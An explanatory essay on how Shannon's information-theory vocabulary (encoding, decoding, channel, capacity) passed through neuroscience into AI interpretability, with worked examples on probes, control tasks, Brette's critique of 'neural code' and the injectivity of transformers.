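# Coding, decoding, channel and capacity: using and judging neuroscience's vocabulary in AI interpretability

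## The communication system behind the words

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the insides of trained neural networks turn an input into an output. Much of its vocabulary is borrowed. Researchers say that part of a network *encodes* the tense of a verb, that a small statistical model *decodes* it, or that two parts share a *channel* of limited *capacity*. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave these words their technical meanings in 1948, with telephone and telegraph lines in mind. Neuroscientists applied them to nerve cells in the 1950s, and interpretability researchers took them mostly from neuroscience. Each time, researchers kept the words but left behind some of the facts that had made their meanings exact.

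### Shannon's scheme

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon divided a communication system into five parts. An information source produces a message. A transmitter encodes the message, turning it into a signal, as a telegraph operator turns letters into dots and dashes. The signal crosses a channel, which is only the medium, such as a pair of wires, a band of radio frequencies or a beam of light. A receiver reverses the transmitter's operation and rebuilds the message for a destination, the person or machine at the far end. A noise source disturbs the signal as it crosses the channel. Engineers now usually say "encoder" for Shannon's transmitter and "decoder" for his receiver.

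What the message means plays no part in the theory. All that matters is that the source selects it from a set of possible messages, and that the system has to work for every one of them, since the designer cannot know which will come up. The amount of information therefore depends on what the source could have sent. If it picks message x with probability p(x), its entropy, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

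The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 uses exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. A code with two digits for every letter would use 2. A source with only one possible message has zero entropy, however complicated the message looks. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π. Nobody needs a channel to send those digits, because a second machine can compute them at the other end.

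Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A die, which *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton, 2018) also uses as an example, illustrates this. Let X be the roll of a fair die, and let Y record only whether the roll is odd or even. The roll has an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Knowing the parity leaves three equally likely rolls, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so parity provides 1 bit about the roll. The measure is symmetric because it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), and it does not show which variable caused the other.

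Capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel allows between its input X and its output Y:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Capacity, C, is the maximum mutual information over every way of choosing the input, so it depends only on the channel, while mutual information also depends on the source. Shannon proved that at any rate below C, some code makes errors as rare as the designer likes, and that no code can do this at rates above C.

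### A channel that flips bits

Suppose a channel accepts a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability 0.1. Whichever digit goes in, the uncertainty about what comes out is

H(Y|X) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

The output is a single binary digit, so H(Y) cannot exceed 1 bit, and it reaches 1 when the source sends 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.469, or about 0.531 bits per use, and 1,000 bits of message need a little over 1,883 uses of the channel. (McDonnell and colleagues work through the same channel and print 0.531 in one place and 0.469 in another. The second number is the loss.)

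A channel that delivers nine binary digits in ten intact transmits less than 0.9 bits per digit, because the receiver can't tell which digits are wrong. In Shannon's example, a line that carries 1,000 digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong transmits 919 bits a second, not 990. If the output is unrelated to the input, half the digits still come out right by chance, as they would if the receiver flipped a coin, but the line transmits no information.

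Other sources get less out of the same bit-flipping channel:

| Share of 1s in the input | H(X) | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.000 |

Only the top row gives the capacity. The middle row's mutual information, 0.211 bits, is for a lopsided source, and reporting it as the capacity would understate the capacity by more than half.

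The obvious way to protect a message against noise is to repeat each digit. Sending a digit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, at a third of the speed. Sending it five times cuts the error rate to about 0.9%, at a fifth of the speed. With this method, making errors rarer always means sending more slowly. Shannon's theorem was surprising because it showed that errors can be made as rare as one likes at any fixed rate under 0.531, provided that the code spreads its redundancy over long blocks of digits.

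All of this depends on three things being settled beforehand: a fixed set of messages with their probabilities, a known noise law that gives the probability p(y|x) of output y for each input x, and a codebook shared by sender and receiver. McDonnell and colleagues picture two people on either side of a brick wall who have agreed that Beethoven's Fifth means rain tomorrow and a hard rock song means sun. The two pieces are so different that noise from a neighbour's lawnmower is unlikely to make the receiver confuse them. Someone who heard the music clearly but lacked the codebook would learn nothing about the weather from it.

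Shannon also used "noise" narrowly, for changes to a signal that vary by chance. If a given signal always comes out changed in the same way, he called the effect distortion. A receiver can undo distortion as long as no two signals come out alike.

### From telegraph lines to nerve cells

Physiologists borrowed from communications technology well before Shannon, as *The Birth of Information in the Brain* (Garson, 2015) recounts. *The Introduction of Information into Neurobiology* (Garson, 2003) traces the use of "information" for the content of nerve impulses to a 1928 book by Edgar Adrian, the physiologist who first recorded from single sensory nerve fibres. Adrian found that a fibre's impulses, or spikes, are all the same size and that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent. He compared them to a string of dots in Morse code, but he had no unit or formula for the information.

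MacKay and McCulloch (1952), in *The limiting information capacity of a neuronal link*, estimated how many bits per second could pass from one nerve cell to the next under two coding schemes. If time is divided into one-millisecond slots, each holding a spike or no spike, the limit is 1,000 bits per second. If the exact interval between spikes carries the message, and the timing is accurate to 0.05 milliseconds, the limit is about 2,900. The estimate therefore depended on which code they assumed. MacKay and McCulloch offered the figures as rough upper limits, attached little weight to their exact values, and thought it unlikely that the nervous system closely resembles either scheme.

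The mapping still became standard. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a 2018 review, describes the stimulus as the channel's input, the neuron as the channel, the response as the output, and spikes as the symbols. Engineers know what counts as a symbol because they design the code, but neuroscientists have to guess, and their guess affects the capacity they calculate. For one simple model neuron, McDonnell and colleagues report a capacity of about 35 bits a second if the message lies in the intervals between spikes, and about 45 if it lies in the number of spikes per time window.

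Meanwhile, neuroscientists were also beginning to use the words more loosely than the mathematics defines them. In *Neural Coding*, a report on a workshop of leading neurophysiologists, Perkel and Bullock (1968) defined their subject as "the representation and transformation of information in the nervous system". They explained in a footnote that they meant information in the everyday sense, which need not be measurable in bits. Some participants already doubted that "code" was the right word. In *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, Cariani and Baker (2025) still describe the nature of the brain's code as arguably the most fundamental unsolved problem in neuroscience.

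Shannon's short editorial *The Bandwagon* (1956) complains that information theory had become a fashion, with applications under way in biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and other fields. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful there, but wrote that establishing this was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would take hypotheses and experiments. For instance, no theorem can establish that a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, so researchers have to test this under many conditions. In a 1961 book quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016), the engineer John R. Pierce described people attaching new terms to old, vague ideas in the hope of clarifying them "by a sort of sympathetic magic". *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication* (2022) objects that researchers still compute bandwidths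 and information contents for neurons without checking whether the theory's conditions hold.

### What is inside an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from small, similar steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The number a unit outputs on a given input is its *activation*. Units are arranged in layers, and a layer's activations form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce a single measure of error.

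Most language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give a description that many interpretability researchers use. The model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and an embedding step turns each token into a vector. A series of blocks follows. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an ordinary layer of units (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. A final unembedding step turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. The blocks do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it:

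new vector = old vector + the layer's output.

The *residual stream* is this running vector at each token position. Every component adds its output to the stream, and later components take their input from it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it applies a linear map to the vector, and "writes" to it when it adds its result. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. This is a looser use of the phrase than Shannon's.

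A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think a network tracks, and they usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. They measure how strongly the feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that direction: for activations (3, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) examines how many features fit into a layer of a given size. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions from which they can still be recovered. The overlap causes what *Toy Models of Superposition* calls interference. A *probe* is a model that a researcher chooses and fits to predict some variable, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations, and it plays no part in the network's own computation.

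### Where a network differs from a telegraph line, and from a brain

The forward pass is normally deterministic, so the same text and weights produce the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. A chatbot's answers vary because a program then draws the next token at random according to the model's scores. In Shannon's terms, any change to a signal between two layers is therefore distortion, not noise. For a network with a discrete input such as text, H(Y|X) is zero, and mutual information reduces to H(Y), the entropy of the activations. Anyone who refers to noise or capacity in such a network has to explain where the noise comes from, because the definition of capacity depends on the noise's probability distribution.

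Interpretability's great advantage over neuroscience is access to the whole network. Perkel and Bullock, writing up a workshop, reported that a rigorous proof of a neural code would require recording simultaneously from the cells that supply a signal, the cells that transform it and the cells that receive it. Few experiments had done this, and some participants thought it might be impossible in the interesting cases. A researcher who has a network's weights can record every activation on any input. The researcher can also intervene by deleting, swapping or shifting activations in the middle of a forward pass, then measure what changes downstream. Animal experiments allow only crude interventions of this kind.

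The codebook is harder to locate. Shannon's sender and receiver agree on one before any message is sent, but the conventions linking a network's early and late layers are a by-product of training, which adjusts all the layers together to reduce the same measure of error. These conventions can be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The numbers in the stream would be different, so a probe fitted to the old ones would generally fail on the new ones, while the adjusted later layers would work as before.

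Training also doesn't require any part of the network to reconstruct the original message, which is the sole function of Shannon's receiver. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting "unembedding" to be the inverse of "embedding", though the name suggests it. A transformer stripped of all its blocks, with only those two steps left, can at best estimate which token tends to follow the current one. Given "Barack", it gives a high score to "Obama", whereas a true decoder would return "Barack".

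## Settling which meaning of a word is intended

Engineers call most language models "decoder-only" transformers, although no part of such a model has to recover an original message. The name comes from machine translation, where the first transformers had an encoder that turned the source sentence into vectors and a decoder that wrote the translation. Later language models kept only the decoder, along with its name. Like related words, "decoder" can change meaning within a paper, referring first to the language model itself and later to a probe that the researchers fitted to it.

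| Word | Where it appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Shannon's scheme | The transmitter, which turns a message into a signal by an agreed code |
| | Autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) | The half that turns the input into an intermediate vector |
| | Translation model | The half that turns the source sentence into vectors |
| | Researcher's encoding model | A fitted function that predicts activations from variables |
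| Decoder | Shannon's scheme | The receiver, which rebuilds the message |
| | Autoencoder | The half that rebuilds the input from the intermediate vector |
| | Translation model | The half that writes the sentence in the new language |
| | Researcher's decoding model, or probe | A fitted function that predicts a variable from activations |
| Decoding | Text generation | Choosing each next token from the model's scores, for example by always taking the highest |
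| Channel | Shannon's scheme | The medium between sender and receiver, usually a noisy one |
| | Image network | One feature map: a grid of activations that share the same weights. A colour photograph enters as three (red, green and blue) |
| | Brain recording | The signal from one electrode |
| | Cell biology | A protein pore that lets ions through a cell's membrane |
| Code | Shannon's scheme | The agreed table that links messages to signals |
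| | Neuroscience | Often any regular relation between a stimulus and spikes |
| | Autoencoder | The intermediate vector itself |

Two of these usages give "encoding" and "decoding" opposite meanings. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines a decoding model as one that infers a feature of the world from neural activity, and an encoding model as one that predicts the activity from features. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend both kinds of model to interpretability researchers. But many of those researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a short list of active features and then rebuild the activations from the list. The autoencoder's encoder maps activations to features, which a neuroscientist would call decoding, and its decoder maps features back to activations,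 which a neuroscientist would call encoding.

### Brette's case against "neural code"

"Code" has caused the most argument. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argues that the word is often inappropriate for neurons because people who use it tend to make three claims at once: that neural activity varies with some property of the stimulus (correspondence), that it stands for that property to whatever reads it (representation), and that it helps produce behaviour as a message sent along a line would (causation). Brette accepts the first claim but disputes the other two.

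Heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so an experimenter could estimate the runner's speed from a recording of them. Few people would say that the heart encodes running speed, though, because the two only correspond, and nothing in the body uses the heartbeat to measure how fast the legs are moving.

Even correspondence is weaker than it looks, because a measured code depends on details of the experiment that are not present in the spikes. Brette's reply to his commentators, *Neural coding: the bureaucratic model of the brain* (2019), gives an example from hearing. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by the difference in loudness between the two ears. Neurons in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, fire at a rate that rises or falls steadily with this difference, and for decades researchers said that these neurons encode it. But their firing also depends on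 the sound's overall level, its spectrum and the difference in its arrival time at the two ears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell fires 40 spikes a second when a quiet sound is 5 decibels louder on one side, and also when a loud sound is 10 decibels louder on that side. The experimenter chose the overall level and so can work out the loudness difference from the firing rate, but a neuron that receives only the spikes cannot. In 2018 a team found that experimenters had mistakenly been recording local interneurons instead of the principal neurons that project to other areas. The principal neurons respond only briefly to sounds from one side. For years, experimenters had been decoding activity that the rest of the brain does not receive in that form.

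Brette objects to representation on the grounds that a code informs only someone who already knows what its signals refer to. The experimenter knows this, having presented the stimuli. If the brain needs an inner reader with the same knowledge, that reader's understanding must also be explained, and so on without end. Brette grants that "a neuron encodes a stimulus" can literally report a correlation, but the phrase becomes a metaphor when someone adds that the brain "reads" or "decodes" the result. A decoder in the strict sense converts signals back into the terms of the original message, whereas the brain does not, for example, convert its response to a sound back into decibels.

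Brette objects that the coding picture treats causation as a chain (stimulus, code, decoder, behaviour), whereas neurons act on one another in loops and their timing matters. He compares the chain to a bureaucracy in which each official fills in a form and passes it on. He also describes a car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Anyone who decides to arrive earlier finds a space, so both observation and experiment suggest that arriving early causes people to find one. The boss concludes that everybody should get up earlier, but two people would still be unable to park.

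### The replies

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, answer only the objection about causation. They argue that biologists routinely assign functions to parts of an organism, as when they say the heart circulates blood, and may do the same for parts of a brain. They add that a system can form a loop overall even if encoding and decoding run one way between each pair of elements, and that step-by-step models approximate many continuous, looping systems very well. Brette replies with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn, but the three together are stuck, which studying only pairs would not reveal. The example shows that pairwise findings can be incomplete, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, so Barack and Jaegle's point stands as long as nobody treats a pairwise finding as an account of the whole system.

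Other commentators wanted to restrict the word "code" or defend it. Bjorn Merker, whom Brette quotes, reserves it for "rule-governed relations of correspondence between two domains" in which a different assignment would have worked as well. The genetic code qualifies because another table linking triplets of DNA letters to amino acids could have worked too. Justin Garson argued that Adrian could hardly have asked how firing relates to stimuli without the coding metaphor. Brette answers that meteorologists relate air pressure to rain without one. He does accept that questions about noise and redundancy are legitimate where light or sound becomes a nerve signal, and perhaps along the optic nerve. Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that a decoder in the head would amount to a little person who deciphers the code, but thinks that Brette's audience already accepts this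 and that Turing's theory of computation already provides a way around the problem.

There is a similar dispute over whether the brain is a computer. Richards and Lillicrap (2022), in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, argue that the answer depends on the definition. In computer science, a computer is physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function, and by that definition they count the brain as literally a computer, though it isn't one by the definition common elsewhere. Fixing the definition of "code" also helps, but it doesn't end the argument, because researchers usually go wrong by changing the definition partway through. They show a correspondence, call it a code, and then draw conclusions that require something to read the code.

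*Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, by Santoro, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (2019), argues that coding is an insufficient guide for building an intelligent agent. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, specified its goals, how it plans and how it learns, and none of this depended fundamentally on ideas about neural codes. An agent's own decisions also determine what it observes next, so it has no fixed set of stimuli to encode. This argument is about engineering and has little bearing on interpretability, since Santoro and colleagues accept that researchers can usefully analyse a network's representations after training.

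### Splitting "represents" into measurable parts

Pohl and colleagues split the evidence that a response r represents a feature s into four relations, and define three of them with Shannon's quantities. The letter n stands for any other feature that might matter.

- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature explains.
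- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), which is 1 if the other feature makes no difference to the response once s is fixed.
- Functionality, which has no such formula, means that later processes use the response as a source of information about s. Establishing it takes causal evidence, ideally from an intervention.

Their running example is the ripeness of apples, and adding numbers to it shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose that half the apples are ripe, that 90% of ripe apples are red and 90% of unripe ones green, and that a unit outputs 1 for red and 0 for green. The output matches ripeness 90% of the time, just as the bit-flipping channel's output matches its input, and the two share 0.531 bits of information. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, so sensitivity and specificity are both 0.531. But among apples of one colour the output never changes, so it carries no information about their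 ripeness. Invariance to colour is 1 − 0.469/0.469, or zero. A researcher who never considered colour would report a fairly good code for ripeness, even though the unit tracks colour.

The formulas need care in a network without random noise. If n includes everything else about the input, then s and n together fix the response, and invariance is zero for any response that still varies once s is fixed. Anyone claiming invariance therefore has to name the features it covers. Sensitivity, by contrast, can too easily reach 1. Take 1,024 equally likely film reviews, half of them positive, each producing a different activation vector. The vector identifies the review, so its sensitivity is 1 both to sentiment and to whether the review has an even number of letters. Its specificity to sentiment is 1 bit out of 10, or 0.1.

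In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three conceptions of representation: a state that carries information, a state whose information is useful or in a usable format, and a state that the system actually uses. They compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. The retina's signals contain an object's identity, but extracting it takes a complicated decoder, so whether information is usable always depends on the assumed reader.

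Not everyone wants such repairs. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa see the term's ambiguity as a sign of science in progress and oppose calls to eliminate it. Sprevak and Fallon report a different criticism in *Intro to the Symposium*, where they say John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that an earlier version of Pohl and colleagues' work overstates what neural representations explain and predict. For judging a single statement, the dispute matters less than which of the relations the evidence supports.

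### Which objections apply to an artificial network

The dependence on experimental details applies just as much to artificial networks. A direction that separates good film reviews from bad ones may fail on medical notes, where a "positive" result is often bad news. The number along that direction does not show which kind of text produced it. Later layers have more information than the neuron that receives only 40 spikes, because they receive the whole vector, and other parts of it may indicate the kind of text. Researchers also have an advantage over that neuron, because they can run the network on as many kinds of text as they like.

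The regress of inner readers mostly disappears in a transformer, because each reader is an attention layer or an MLP whose weights show exactly what arithmetic it performs on the vector it receives. It doesn't need to understand sentiment. Brette also asks how a brain's decoding could stay matched to a changing code when the receiving neurons have no separate access to the stimulus. In a trained network, the layers match because they were trained together, and their weights normally stay fixed afterwards. His narrower complaint about "decode" still holds, since a later layer turns one vector into another and need not recover any property of the text, and the label "sentiment" comes from the researcher.

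Circular causation is a weak objection to claims about a single forward pass, because layer 13 cannot affect layer 12 at the same token position and nothing depends on spike timing. Loops do arise when a model writes text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and when it acts as an agent in a changing environment. Even without loops, the car park example is a fair warning, because the effect of changing one component while holding the others fixed may not predict the effect of changing several.

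Another objection, which applies unchanged to AI models, comes from the commentator Dobromir Rahnev, whom Brette cites with approval. Rahnev distinguishes a system that behaves *as if* it calculated some quantity from one that actually calculates it. A model that sorts reviews correctly behaves as if it had a sentiment variable, but that alone does not show that layer 12 contains one.

### A five-part check

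Shannon's scheme can serve as a checklist for any claim that a network encodes something. The person making or judging the claim names five things:

1. **Sender:** the component that produces the activity.
2. **Message:** the set of alternatives, and how often each occurs.
3. **Medium:** the exact activations in question.
4. **Reader:** whatever takes the activity in.
5. **Codebook:** whatever settles which activity goes with which message.

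Each then gets one of three marks. "Found in the network" means someone has located it in the weights or the running model. "Supplied by the researcher" means it belongs to the experiment. "Absent" means the evidence identifies nothing in that role, though a later study might.

A language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens, clearly uses a code. The tokenizer is the sender, the text is the message, the list of numbers is the medium, the embedding step is the reader, and the vocabulary file is the codebook. This meets even Merker's strict definition of a code, because an engineer could swap the numbers of two tokens and the matching entries in the model's tables without changing the model's behaviour. Some networks, such as image compressors with a stored table of permitted vectors, also contain their own explicit codebook.

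Take the claim "layer 12 encodes sentiment". Suppose a researcher runs labelled film reviews through a language model, records the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of each review, and fits a linear probe that labels 90% of new reviews correctly.

| Part | In this study | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Layer 12 or anything before it | Absent |
| Message | "Positive" or "negative", according to the labels | Supplied by the researcher |
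| Medium | The residual stream after layer 12, at the last token | Found in the network |
| Reader | The probe | Supplied by the researcher |
| Codebook | The probe's weights | Supplied by the researcher |

The sender is missing because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose that on some review, the stream's dot product with the probe's direction is 2.4 after layer 11 and 2.6 after layer 12. Layer 12 then added only 0.2, and earlier components wrote more than nine-tenths of what the probe picks up. "Layer 12" might mean the layer's own output or the stream at that depth, and the claim is much more doubtful if it means the layer's own output.

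The message needs the same kind of check as the apples. If 90% of the positive reviews contain the word "great" and 90% of the negative ones do not, a direction that tracks only that word would also score 90%. The researcher can test for this possibility with reviews such as "a great cast in a dreadful film", or by comparing positive and negative reviews that all contain "great".

To find a reader, the researcher looks beyond the probe to later attention layers and MLPs. The researcher can shift the stream along the probe's direction and measure whether the model's next words become more favourable. If they do, and the researcher can trace the change to particular components, those components are the reader. How they respond to each end of the direction is at least part of the network's own codebook.

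Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that, on these film reviews, a linear probe predicts the positive or negative label from the residual stream after layer 12 with 90% accuracy.

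## Decoding and encoding: testing whether a variable can be read from activity

Most evidence that a network encodes a variable comes from probes, which predict the variable from activations, or from encoding models, which predict activations from the variable. The two methods test different things, and a high score from either can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Fitting and scoring the two models

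Suppose that the researcher in the film-review example has 10,000 labelled reviews. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions, each review becomes a vector h of 768 numbers, plus a label. The researcher puts 2,000 reviews aside and uses the rest to find weights w and a constant b for which the score

w · h + b

is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. A logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the correct labels get as much probability as possible. A penalty on large weights makes it harder to memorise individual reviews. The researcher tunes this penalty on part of the training data and only then measures accuracy on the 2,000 reviews that played no part in the fitting.

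Without that last step, the accuracy is meaningless, because a linear probe with 768 weights can normally fit any labels on 768 reviews, even random ones. The accuracy also needs a baseline. If 80% of the reviews are positive, a probe that always predicts "positive" is right 80% of the time. Researchers report this majority baseline or use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class. Another common baseline is the accuracy of the same probe fitted to a network with random weights.

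For an encoding model, the researcher describes each review by a list of variables, such as its sentiment, its length and the genre of the film, and fits a formula that predicts each of the 768 activations from the list. The usual method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on squared weights. The score on held-out reviews is

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activations).

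An R² of 0.3 means that the listed variables predict 30% of the variance. The other 70% is the unexplained variance.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that an encoding model can serve as a rough theory of the brain's processing because it runs in the same direction. When an animal looks at a picture, the picture causes the activity, and an encoding model predicts the activity from the picture. A decoding model runs in the opposite direction, from activity to picture. It can show that information is present, and in what format, but not how the brain produced it. The same is true of a language model, where the text causes the activations.

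Kriegeskorte and Douglas also stress that a result holds only as widely as its test data. A decoder that can tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog in new recordings of the same two pictures could do so even with recordings from the retina, where the pictures also produce different patterns. To show that a brain area separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder on different cats and dogs. In an artificial network, repeating the same inputs adds no test at all, because the same review produces the same activations every time. Testing a probe on its training reviews, or near copies of them, measures only how well it memorized them. A probe that works on new film reviews may still fail on restaurant reviews.

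### Why fitted weights mislead

A unit can have a large weight in a successful probe without carrying any information about the variable being decoded. Suppose that unit A outputs s + n, where s is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and n depends only on the review's length, which is unrelated to its sentiment. Unit B outputs n alone. B carries no information about sentiment, but the best linear decoder is A − B, which recovers s exactly and gives B a weight as large as A's. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect in brain scans, where a decoder can put a large negative weight on a spot that contains only noise because subtracting it cancels the noise elsewhere.

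A useful unit can also get a weight of zero. If two units carry the same signal, a penalty that favours few non-zero weights may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Kriegeskorte and Douglas's simplest advice is to interpret a model's accuracy rather than its weights.

Interpretability researchers often treat a sentiment probe's weights as "the sentiment direction". In the example the weights are (1, −1), but when sentiment changes and length stays fixed, the activations move along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Someone who shifts the activations along the probe's weights, hoping to change only sentiment, also changes the length signal in unit B.

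Encoding models have a related problem. If a review's pleasantness and intensity predict the activations, their sum and difference predict them equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, following the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen, use the term "feature fallacy" for treating a good fit as confirmation of the particular features in the model. A penalty on the weights narrows the choice, but infinitely many equivalent sets of features remain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn against treating one model's better-than-chance prediction as evidence for that model. Similarly, a significant linear correlation shows that two variables depend on each other, but not that the relationship is linear. Testing a theory of what a layer computes requires comparing how much several competing models explain.

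### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose it labels words by part of speech. If the activity identifies each word, the probe can memorise that word's usual label, such as "verb" for "walk", even if the network represents no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it in two steps. The researcher first gives every distinct word in the dataset a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become a preposition. The researcher then relabels the whole text accordingly, with "walk" a preposition wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. No grammar can help with this task, only memory for words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

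selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe scores 96% on the real labels and 70% on the random ones. Its selectivity is the difference, 26 points. If a small neural network scores 97% and 92%, its selectivity is only 5 points, so its extra point of accuracy is poor evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy. They also found that two layers of ELMo, an early language model, differed only slightly in accuracy but greatly in selectivity.

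*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because the control task differs from the linguistic task in more than the absence of grammar. The control task gives "love" one label everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and the best possible model for the control task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most frequent label for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Replacing the trained language model with one that had random weights substantially reduced accuracy on the control task for all three kinds of probe tested. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so selectivity isn't a clean measure of either.

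A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate internal states that lead a model to the right answer from states that do not. The states come from different positions in the model's written reasoning, and some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by identifying only the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must pick up more than position.

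*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property. If each film review is given a random label, no probe can predict the labels of new reviews, so the control accuracy will be about 50%. A sentiment probe with 90% accuracy then has a selectivity of 40 points, even if it tracks only the word "great". To rule that out, a researcher can test whether the presence of "great" and the activations together predict the sentiment label better than the presence of "great" alone. Only the improvement is evidence that the activations carry information about sentiment beyond that word.

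### Nearly every prompt leaves a different trace

Even a well-controlled probe result depends on what kind of probe the researcher allowed, and a theorem about transformers shows how much. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it produces a different vector at the last token for every possible prompt.

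The proof starts from two different prompts and the squared distance D between their last vectors, which is zero when the prompts collide. Because the network consists of smooth operations such as sums, products and exponentials, D is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on paper has no area. Suppose a toy network has a single weight θ, and one prompt gives θ while another gives θ². Then D = (θ − θ²)², which is zero only when θ is 0 or 1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either.

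Nikolaou and colleagues show that D is not zero everywhere by constructing, for any two prompts, a set of weights that separates them. For example, if the prompts first differ at the fifth token, they set an attention head so that the last position copies from the fifth. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the weights that make any pair collide still take up no volume in total. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, can't squash a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

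The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random starting weights from a continuous distribution and a finite number of training steps. It also assumes smooth components, so the proof doesn't cover the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and has a corner at that point. A designer could force a collision by giving two words the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched existing models for collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, computer code and other sources, compared about 5 billion pairs of last vectors, and found no collisions. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. For two smaller models, they then took ten prompts with very similar vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared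 more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

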